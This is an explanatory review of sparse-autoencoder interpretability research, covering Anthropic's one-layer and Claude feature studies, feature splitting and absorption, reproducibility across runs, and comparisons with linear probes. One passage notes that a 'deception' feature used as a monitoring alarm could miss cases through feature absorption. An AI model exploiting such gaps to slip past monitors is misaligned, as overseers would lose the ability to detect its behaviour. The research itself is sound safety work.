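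The team's most detailed example is a feature for Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use. A physiologist who thinks that a cell responds to faces would check that it is silent for other things and that it responds to most faces. To do the same for millions of tokens, the team needed an automatic detector of Arabic that did not depend on the SAE. Their detector computes

score = log [P(string, given that it is Arabic) / P(string)]

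The score is positive if the string is more likely in Arabic than in text generally. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals the probability that the string is Arabic divided by the share of Arabic in the text overall. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens, so the ratio for a string of only Arabic letters is about 1/0.0013, or 770. If the string contains any other character, the detector sets the probability of Arabic to one in ten billion, which makes the score strongly negative. Even a full stop at the end of an Arabic sentence has this effect, so the detector misses some tokens that a reader would count as Arabic.

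Arabic accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, over 600 times its share of the text. It accounts for 25% of the tokens that barely activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it at a strength above 5.

A feature specific to Arabic script could still miss most Arabic text. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between this feature's activity and the detector's score was 0.74, which is high but leaves room for misses. Other features respond to some of the Arabic text it misses. In a random sample of text, the feature was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and each time another Arabic feature was active instead. The model's tokenizer also splits many Arabic letters into two tokens. This feature usually responds only to the second, while another feature responds to the first.

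These measurements show only what the feature responds to, and an SAE could pick up patterns in the text that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses this feature, the team ablated it. They ran the model up to the MLP layer, multiplied the feature's direction by its strength, subtracted the result from the activation vector, and let the model finish its prediction. In the examples they show, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

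They also did the equivalent of stimulating a cell. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at the highest value they had seen. The model produced Arabic script instead of continuing the count. This shows what the feature can do under an artificial condition, unlike the ablation, which shows what it contributes on ordinary text. Both results are independent support for the label, because the SAE learned only from the activation vectors, not from how the model used them.

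### Was there an Arabic neuron all along?

The team checked whether the SAE had simply found a neuron that already stood for Arabic. They looked at the 20 inputs that most strongly activated each of the 512 neurons. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20, with one example in Arabic, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic script.

The feature's direction also involves many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. If the direction matched a single neuron, that neuron would have a coefficient of 1 and all others would have 0. The three coefficients largest in magnitude are negative, so the feature partly consists of certain neurons being less active.

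The neuron most similar in activity to the feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and Arabic is a small part of that mixture. Cammarata might count "text that isn't in English" as one main meaning, which would make the neuron readable by his standard. But a researcher who looked only at this neuron could not tell Arabic from Russian or Korean, because that distinction is visible only in the population.

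### Three more features

The team repeated these tests on features for DNA sequences written as strings of A, C, G and T, for Hebrew script, and for base64, which writes computer data as letters, digits and two symbols. They also trained another SAE on the second network and matched each feature to the one there whose activity was most similar on the same text.

| Feature | Correlation with its detector | Correlation with the closest feature in the second network |
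|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Bricken and colleagues attribute the low correlation for base64, 0.38, mostly to the detector. It treats base64 as a random sequence of 64 permitted characters, so it also accepts other strings, such as hexadecimal numbers, which use only the digits and the letters A to F. The SAE has a separate feature for hexadecimal numbers. Two other features also cover parts of base64.

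This explanation is plausible, but if researchers can blame the detector whenever it disagrees with the feature, no correlation would be low enough to count against their label. The team reduced this risk for the DNA feature by reading a sample of the tokens on which it and the detector disagreed. The feature was right in all but two cases. For instance, the detector missed DNA written with spaces between groups of letters. The feature was also active on the characters "5'-", which aren't DNA but often come just before it, and ablating the feature there made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

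### How readable is a typical feature?

The team chose these four features because it is easy to write detectors for them. To find out whether they are typical, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated a random sample of features and neurons without being told which were which. He formed an interpretation of each and then gave points for:

- his confidence in the interpretation (up to 3)
- how well the activations fitted it (up to 5)
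- how well the effects on output tokens fitted it (up to 3, with an extra point if some effects didn't fit but were clearly weaker than those that did)
- how specific it was (up to 3)

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because the extra point isn't available when the effects already have full marks.

Because the strongest examples alone can be misleading, the team divided each unit's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could not think of any interpretation.

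That is a very large gap, and a small bias is unlikely to have produced it. But there was only one rater, and he had helped write the paper. He may also have been able to guess which units were features, because features are inactive more often. On randomly chosen examples, an average of 88% of a feature's activations were zero, compared with 54% for neurons.

The score of 0 also looks hard to reconcile with Cammarata's estimate that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning. But GPT-2 XL is a very different model, with 600 times as many MLP neurons. Jermyn also gave weak activations as much weight as strong ones in his ratings. Someone using current AI tools to look for chains of related meanings might find more in the 512 neurons than he did.

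The team ran a larger test using the method from the GPT-2 XL study, with Anthropic's model Claude in place of GPT-4. Claude's explanations predicted activity considerably better for features than for neurons.

Claude also used the explanations to predict which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely. In each list of tokens it was given, half were among those whose scores the feature or neuron raised most and half were random, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons. This test is useful because an explanation based on what activates a feature may not describe the feature's effect on the model's output.

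The activity test had a weakness that the team describes in an appendix. Half of the examples came from text that activated the feature, although most features are active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. When the team weighted the examples by how common they are, many features scored close to zero. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and its explanation wrongly predicts activity on one token in 1,000. The explanation produces 100 false alarms for every token that activates the feature. It may still help a person understand what the feature is about, but it would be a bad substitute for the feature.

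### What does 79% of the loss mean?

Even if every feature were readable, the features together might miss much of what the layer does. To estimate how much they capture, the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They compared this with the damage from setting all the layer's activations to zero:

loss recovered = (loss without the layer − loss with the SAE) / (loss without the layer − original loss)

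Suppose the model's original loss is 3.0 and rises to 4.0 without the layer. If the loss with the SAE is 3.21, the SAE recovers (4.0 − 3.21)/(4.0 − 3.0) = 79% of the difference. In the real model, the main SAE recovered 79%, and the largest one, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues warn against taking these figures at face value, partly because the remaining loss gets harder to recover. The largest SAE has 32 times as many features as the main one, but it still leaves about a quarter as much of the loss unrecovered as the main one does. The team expects a long tail of rare features that each account for very little.

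They also consider the percentages too high, because a model without its MLP layer may be an unusually bad baseline. In the example, if a crude substitute for the layer already lowered the loss from 4.0 to 3.3, the same SAE would recover only (3.3 − 3.21)/(3.3 − 3.0) = 30% of the remaining gap. The team mentions informal experiments in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages.

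Finally, the reconstruction can recover the loss without anyone being able to explain it, because it uses the exact strength of every feature, including features that nobody understands and weak activations that don't fit their labels. A stricter test would replace each feature's activity with the activity predicted from its written explanation. At 2023 prices, the team estimated that doing this for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

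### Features of the model or of the text?

Text has its own structure, and some of it survives in a network's activations regardless of what the network has learned. An SAE might therefore find readable features even in a network that has learned nothing. To test this, the team randomly shuffled the entries within each of the trained model's weight tables, then trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations.

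Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to arbitrary-looking parts of broad categories like computer code, and the team couldn't make sense of them. Jermyn rated the trained model's features higher.

But in the automated test of activity, the features from the shuffled network had a higher median score than those from the trained one. The team attributed this to single-token features, which are very easy to describe and predict. When they set those aside, the trained network's features scored higher, and the shuffled network's remaining features scored about as well as polysemantic neurons.

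Setting aside single-token features is reasonable, since the question is whether training produced anything more complex. The result still shows that a high score for predicting activity is not evidence that a model has learned the feature. Researchers later studied this problem by testing random networks. The effects on output tokens are better evidence, because Claude predicted them no better than chance for the shuffled network, as expected when the weights that produce them have been randomly rearranged.

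### One feature becomes three

The sparse autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64. The one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The team calls this feature splitting.

The model has three features for base64 strings, which look random, and it wasn't obvious at first why it would need more than one. One feature responds mainly to letters and another to digits. Both predict more base64, but the digit feature gives much lower scores to tokens made of digits. This is because the tokenizer would have joined two consecutive digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit.

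The third feature was more puzzling, until the team noticed that it responded strongly to the string "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded other strings that activated it and found ordinary text, which they did not find when they decoded the top examples for the other two features. Nobody had been looking for a feature like this, so the finding illustrates an advantage of a method that doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for.

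Features for common words split even more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. The smallest dictionary had one for "the" in mathematical writing, which raised the scores of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary had narrower features, including one for machine learning that raised the scores of "dataset" and "classifier". Some features merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so they don't form a simple tree.

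A separate feature for "the" in physics text is a local code for a combination. The model could instead represent "the" and "physics" with two features that are active together. Bricken and colleagues give two possible explanations for the combined feature. The SAE may have created it because the L1 penalty favours descriptions with fewer active features, as in the earlier example where one diagonal direction had a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Alternatively, the model itself may use the combination.

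The argument for the second explanation resembles the case for mixed selectivity. Suppose a feature for "the" adds 2 to the score of every noun, and a feature for physics adds 2 to the score of every physics word. After "the" in a physics text, "Lagrangian" gains 4, but "dog" and "oscillates" each gain 2, although neither is a good guess. A single feature for "the" in physics texts can raise the score of "Lagrangian" without raising the other two. The team thinks the model does this at least some of the time, but the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

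Splitting also complicates the claim that 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of features. The team kept finding new features as the dictionaries grew, and many seem readable. But if a feature can always split further, the total depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose. Bricken and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes to different resolutions, and suggest that a small dictionary could summarize a large one.

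### Do two networks learn the same features?

For each feature in the main SAE, the team found the feature in the second network whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons between the two networks in the same way. The comparison slightly favours features, since each feature had thousands of possible matches while each neuron had only 512. Even so, it suggests that the SAE does not produce arbitrary features each time.

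Features that respond to the same text can have different effects on the output scores. The two Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91 in their activity but only 0.23 in their effects. In an extreme case, two features that respond to a journal's abbreviation in citations had a correlation of 0.98 in activity, but their effects were negatively correlated. Both strongly raised the score of the full stop that comes next, but their other effects had little in common. The team suspects that these other effects are interference from superposition, and that they do little harm because they change the scores of tokens that were already very unlikely. When the team counted only the effects on the tokens that actually came next, similarity in activity matched similarity in effects well.

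Comparing two networks of the same design that learn from the same text is the easiest test of universality. The team also found some looser evidence in other models. An earlier Anthropic model with a different activation function had single neurons for base64, hexadecimal numbers and words in capitals. Some features for regions, such as Canada and Australia, resembled units in CLIP. But the team found no clear counterpart to CLIP's emotion units, and the features it found for people were much narrower than CLIP's, or than the cells that responded to Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry.

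Neel Nanda repeated the core of the study on a different one-layer model and published his results in a comment alongside the paper. Many of his SAE's features were readable, and 92% of the features had directions spread over more than ten neurons. But more than half of his features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder weights. He could not work out what their shared direction meant. It appeared again when he changed the random starting point, which he took as a sign that it was a real property of the model, though a direction that recurs across training runs does not necessarily have a meaning that people can find. Bricken and colleagues thought that their own very rare features were a by-product of training the SAE.

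### Features that take turns

Some features activate each other, or themselves, through the text the model writes. An active base64 feature makes base64 tokens more likely. If the model produces one, that token activates the feature again at the next step, so the model can keep writing base64. Bricken and colleagues compare such loops to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to rules.

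Variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE involve two features. One responds to words in capitals and predicts an underscore, and the other responds to the underscore and predicts another word in capitals. For HTML, the code that web pages are written in, Bricken describes a cycle of four:

1. A feature responds to the bracket that opens a tag and predicts the tag's name.
2. Another responds to the name and predicts the bracket that closes the tag.
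3. A third responds to the closing bracket and predicts a line break or spaces.
4. A fourth responds to the spaces and predicts the opening of a new tag.

One of the larger dictionaries has a chain of features that follows part of a standard phrase in software licences, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". The model seems to have memorized this text.

Each feature in these chains affects the next only by changing what the model writes. The features don't connect to each other inside the network, so the chains are not circuits in the usual sense. The team also points out that the model was never trained to produce these chains. It learned to predict real text, in which a closing bracket often comes before a line break, and the cycle follows from that.

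The simple diagrams come from the smallest dictionary, where features are broad, and they leave things out. The HTML cycle, for example, doesn't cover what happens when a tag contains a link. With more features, the same behaviour would need a much more complicated diagram, so the diagrams are simple partly because of the level of detail the team chose.

### What the study leaves open

The nearly linear path from features to output scores made the model easy to study, but Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that it could also make the results less likely to hold in deeper models. Cunningham and colleagues' work on somewhat larger models gave the team some confidence that the results would carry over. For a single layer of 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 features per neuron would have a million features. Its encoder and decoder would each need 10,000 weights per feature, or 20 billion in total.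 Bricken's team was also concerned that training such an SAE might cost more than training the language model.

Weak activations remain a problem even in the small model. Many features fitted their labels across their whole range of activity, but some fitted only in the top 60% of that range and were much harder to interpret below it. Most activations are weak, so the labels for these features may be wrong on most of the tokens that activate them. This is less serious because strong activations have more influence on the output.

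Bricken and colleagues list three possible reasons for the weak activations that don't fit the Arabic label. The detector may miss some Arabic text. The language model may assign a small probability to Arabic and represent it by a weak activation. Or the SAE may be too small, so that features it has no room for show up as weak activity in the features it does have. They add that a learned direction might be at a slight angle to the correct one. A better SAE would remove errors caused by a missing feature or a wrong angle, but it would keep weak activations that represent the model's uncertainty, because those are part of how the model works.

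Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is made of features or whether features are only a convenient way to describe it. They see the similarity between the two networks as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. Feature splitting makes it harder to say which features those are, since dictionaries of different sizes give different lists. They guess that there is an ideal set of features which larger dictionaries approach. But they allow that there may be no correct number, because some of what a model represents could vary continuously, and a larger dictionary could always divide it more finely.

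## Does dictionary learning find the units that larger models use?

Bricken's team had studied a very small one-layer model. In 2023, nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would still find readable features in large commercial models, or whether training the autoencoders would be affordable.

### Millions of features

Both questions had fairly encouraging answers within eight months. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because it has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.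 About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had learned only from text. The Halle Berry cell similarly responded to both her photographs and her written name. The feature was weakly active for other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, much as the Aniston cell responded to Lisa Kudrow.

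To test what the feature does, the team held it at ten times its highest recorded value while the model answered questions. The model then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This confirms that the feature is related to the bridge, but ordinary text would never push it that high.

Tests of another feature, for errors in computer code, were more informative. The feature responded to a variable misspelled as "rihgt", to division by zero and to similar mistakes in other programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the team forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced a made-up error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the fault. The second result is hard to explain if the feature only responds to odd-looking strings.

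Most of these features did not correspond to single neurons. For 82% of the features in a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activity.

The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the text. The team estimated from this pattern that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have its own feature. The information can still be present without a dedicated feature. For example, features for large cities that aren't capitals and for New York State would together specify New York City.

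OpenAI did similar work on GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. They replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, a simpler rule that keeps the k most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

The L1 penalty makes even the correct features too weak. Suppose a single feature should have a strength of 3. With the penalty, the SAE chooses the strength a that minimizes (3 − a)² + λa, which is a = 3 − λ/2. If λ is 1, the feature gets a strength of 2.5. TopK avoids this because it doesn't penalize strength, and it lets researchers choose the number of active features directly. Gao and colleagues also found ways to keep nearly all features alive at the largest sizes they tried.

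### Following an answer through the layers

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for studying the steps in between. It uses transcoders, which are related to SAEs. An SAE reproduces a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active features. Researchers can substitute transcoders for the MLP layers and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. Roughly, the contribution is the feature's strength multiplied by the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. A feature with a strength of 3 and an overlap of 0.4 would add 1.2 to the later feature's input.

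In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The traced graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model seemed to work out the state as an intermediate step, and also to have a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

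The trace is incomplete because the transcoders only approximate the layers they replace. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

It also doesn't settle whether the features are the model's own units. Arora, Wu and colleagues traced the same kind of question, from city to state to capital, using MLP neurons instead of learned features, and they could also change the answer by intervening. Both neurons and learned features can therefore reveal the step through the state. An intervention shows that a direction carries information the model uses, but another way of dividing up the activity might have passed the same test.

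Learned features could be useful for a task, such as steering a model or detecting a harmful request, without being the units in which the network itself represents things. If they are those units, the method should find the same features each time, and their number should not depend on the size of the dictionary. Several groups have tested these predictions.

### Same data, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had about 32,000 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

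The features in the two SAEs come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs them to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share fell to 30%.

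Adding training runs only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single SAE. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in no other. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given a written explanation of this feature scored 0.87 out of 1 at identifying the passages it responded to. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to bits of words, often in other languages.

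So an SAE can miss readable features, and a good explanation of a feature does not guarantee that another run would find it. The overlap between runs rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew. It was also higher for SAEs with the older L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier studies of smaller SAEs found that over 90% of features were shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that another run would find a feature similar to a given one. The average was about 75%. This is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the dictionaries were half the size and the criterion for a match was looser. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared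 in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

The features that reappeared mattered much more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The researchers removed some of these stable features, and then four times as many unstable ones because the unstable ones were less active. Removing the unstable features still did far less damage. Unstable features also tended to be shallow. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

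Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable features aren't just noise. Different runs may find the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. For example, in three dimensions, suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). The directions in each set are at right angles to each other and together span the whole space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the 0.7 criterion the two SAEs would share no features.

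In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region as those from another, but that region is large. By the researchers' measure, it takes up 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. Finding the same region again is a much weaker result than finding the same features again. If the axes inside the region are arbitrary, the individual features are not units of the network, though the region may be.

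A second possible reply is to accept the instability on the grounds that the SAE works equally well whichever features it finds. The limit of this reply is that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts it.

### Is Einstein one feature?

Dictionaries of different sizes also yield different features. Bricken and colleagues saw features split as dictionaries grew, and guessed that larger dictionaries might be approaching an ideal set. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones).

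One test of whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found a complete set of features took features from a larger SAE and added them one at a time to a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If the smaller SAE already represents what an added feature represents, the same activity is counted twice and the reconstruction gets worse. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller SAE lacked that information. Features whose similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 mostly improved the reconstruction.

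For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in an SAE half the size had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where the "make sure" feature was active, reconstruction error was higher than elsewhere by 0.59 in the smaller SAE but only 0.29 in the larger one. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. Enlarging a dictionary therefore adds new features as well as splitting existing ones, which means the smaller dictionaries are incomplete.

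Larger SAEs can combine features that a network represents separately. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes, with colour separate from shape. A small SAE could learn these six features and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one could learn all nine combinations and represent the blue square with a single feature. Training favours the second description because it is sparser.

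They looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training another SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and represented each original direction with about four of them. It represented the feature for Albert Einstein as a sum of features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of such components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

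The components were also similar to the features of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. This is good evidence that many features in a large dictionary are close to sums of features in a smaller one.

It is weaker evidence that the larger features are artificial. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the Einstein direction could contain something that isn't in the sum. The combination might also be useful to the model, as with "the" in physics texts, because "relativity" is a likely word after Einstein's name but not after the name of an arbitrary famous German scientist.

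Leask and colleagues conclude that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to find canonical units, though they don't claim that such units cannot exist. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### The word "short" starts with S

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that a feature's label can be wrong in particular cases. This problem is harder to handle than differences in resolution, which users could address by choosing a dictionary size.

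"A is for Absorption" tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. One SAE from Google DeepMind's large collection for its model Gemma 2 2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". The feature was active on most words that start with S but inactive on "short", even though the model could spell "short".

A feature specific to the word "short" represented its first letter in place of the main "starts with S" feature. Its direction had a component along the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers ablated this feature, the model lost much of its preference for the correct first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating the rest had no significant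 effect. Chanin and colleagues call this phenomenon "feature absorption".

Rewarding sparseness leads to absorption whenever one feature implies another. The researchers showed this with four artificial features at right angles to each other in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made a rare feature, present 5% of the time, occur only alongside a common one, present 25% of the time. The SAE learned to switch off the common feature whenever the rare one was present and to represent the two together with a single direction.

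Absorption lowers the average L1 penalty. If both features have a strength of 1 when present, the correct description has an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, the common feature is active alone 20% of the time, and the combined direction is active 5% of the time with a strength of 1.41. The average penalty falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Training also favors absorption in TopK SAEs, since one active feature replaces two and leaves room for another.

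Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and adjusting size and sparsity could reduce it but not remove it. Their measured rates are probably too low, because their test counted only cases where the main feature was completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominated.

A few missing words hardly matter in a study of first letters, but someone using a "deception" feature as an alarm would need to know that no specific kind of deception had its own feature that stopped the general one from activating. The general feature's strongest examples would not reveal the gap. Absorption also makes it harder to argue that a feature is real because many training runs find it. If training favors the same gap in every run, all the runs can produce the same first-letter feature,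 and it can still fail to activate on "short".

### Good scores on untrained networks

Researchers have usually judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and how well automatic explanations predict when their features activate. Bricken and colleagues found that, once they set aside single-token features, automatic scores differed between their trained one-layer model and one with shuffled weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on deeper models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

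They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights, some of which matched the mean and variance of the trained weights. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that its inputs had no consistent structure to find.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random networks.

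Random networks probably do this well because many of their features, like those in the one-layer control, respond to a single token and are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how each feature's activity was spread over tokens. The entropy of this distribution is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from early to later layers in trained models, as it should if features become more abstract, but stayed low in the random models.

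The result counts against the scores more than against the features. A single-token feature in a random network couldn't pass the tests that Templeton and colleagues gave the code-error feature, because a random network makes no sensible predictions to change. Heap and colleagues accept that some SAE features clearly come from what a model has learned, and recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random network.

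Artificial data allows a more direct check because the true features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. By contrast, Chanin and colleagues' SAE had recovered all four of its features when they were independent, so success on a small, simple example is weak evidence of success on harder ones. How far the 9% applies to a language model depends on how closely the artificial data resembles real activations, which nobody can check without already knowing the model's features.

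Scores also conflict for image models. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested three kinds of SAE on three image models and three collections of photographs in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They cut each picture into a grid and had one model caption the pieces. Another model explained a feature from the captions and predicted its activity on new pictures. The interpretability score is the correlation between predicted and real activity, as in the GPT-2 XL study. The results below are averages over the nine combinations of image model and collection.

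| Kind of SAE | Share of variance reconstructed | Average interpretability score | Share of features active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | 93–99% | 0.26 | About 50% |
| TopK | 90–99% | 0.08 | About 20% |
| Matching pursuit | 89–99% | 0.35 | 0.8% |

All three kinds reconstruct the activations well, but none scores highly on interpretability. Most standard measures of SAE quality did not correlate strongly with one another.

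The last column is a reason for caution, because it shows that the standard and TopK SAEs were hardly sparse. Half or a fifth of their features were active at once, whereas Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary used under 0.03% of its features on a token. Features that are active half the time are unsurprisingly hard to explain. The score may also be low because captions leave out visual details, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. They found a correlation of 0.62 between the score and people's judgements, but they used only two features and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87. The study is better evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply readable features than that image models lack such features.

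### Do features beat simpler tools?

The features SAEs find might be useful even if they aren't the units the network uses. The natural test is to give SAEs a practical task and compare them with the simplest method that could do it.

One such task is detecting whether a text has some property. The simple method is to train a linear probe on the model's activations with labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared this method with SAE probes on many datasets, under difficult conditions such as scarce or partly wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but on average they did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. These conditions might have been expected to favour SAEs, because a probe that can choose among a few readable features has less opportunity to fit chance patterns in the data. Adding SAEs to a combination of other methods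 also gave no consistent gain.

They had also hoped that SAEs would reveal flaws in datasets and misleading correlations. SAEs did, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. The researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win, so they are less likely to have tested SAEs unfairly.

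Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors of harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on requests of a different kind from the training examples. Linear probes did better than SAEs and used little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, although it had earlier released hundreds of SAEs for others to use.

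Steering is the other common test. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of getting a model to work a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Simple methods did better than SAEs, and the simplest, asking for the concept in the prompt, did very well. The Golden Gate experiment had shown that steering with a feature is possible, but had not compared it with asking for the same behavior in the prompt.

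Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since softened that verdict, arguing in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark did not test SAEs at their best. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a standard method that adapts a model by training a small number of extra weights. They fairly call this a partial rebuttal, because much of the appeal of SAEs is that they need no labels. If finding the right feature requires labelled examples, a user could instead train a probe or a steering direction on them.

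However, these comparisons don't show whether the features are the network's own units. A probe learns the one direction that best separates its training examples, which may be a mixture of dozens of the network's units. It could therefore beat any short list of features, even if those features were the network's units. Equally, an SAE could win every comparison by using convenient directions that aren't the network's units.

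The tasks in these studies also suit probes, because the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to detect. Nobody can train a probe for a property they haven't thought of, but an SAE can find one, and the base64 feature for encoded text was a small example. Testing whether SAEs do this often enough in large models to justify training them would require comparing them with a method other than probes, such as having a language model read the same texts and propose patterns.

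### What newer designs change

Researchers have proposed many changes to the original SAE, and a change that helps with one problem can make another worse. TopK removed the shrinking effect of the L1 penalty and made sparsity easy to control, but Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs more dependent on the random seed than L1 ones, even at the same sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each feature and leave activations above it unchanged, improved reconstruction. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that better reconstruction in newer designs may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

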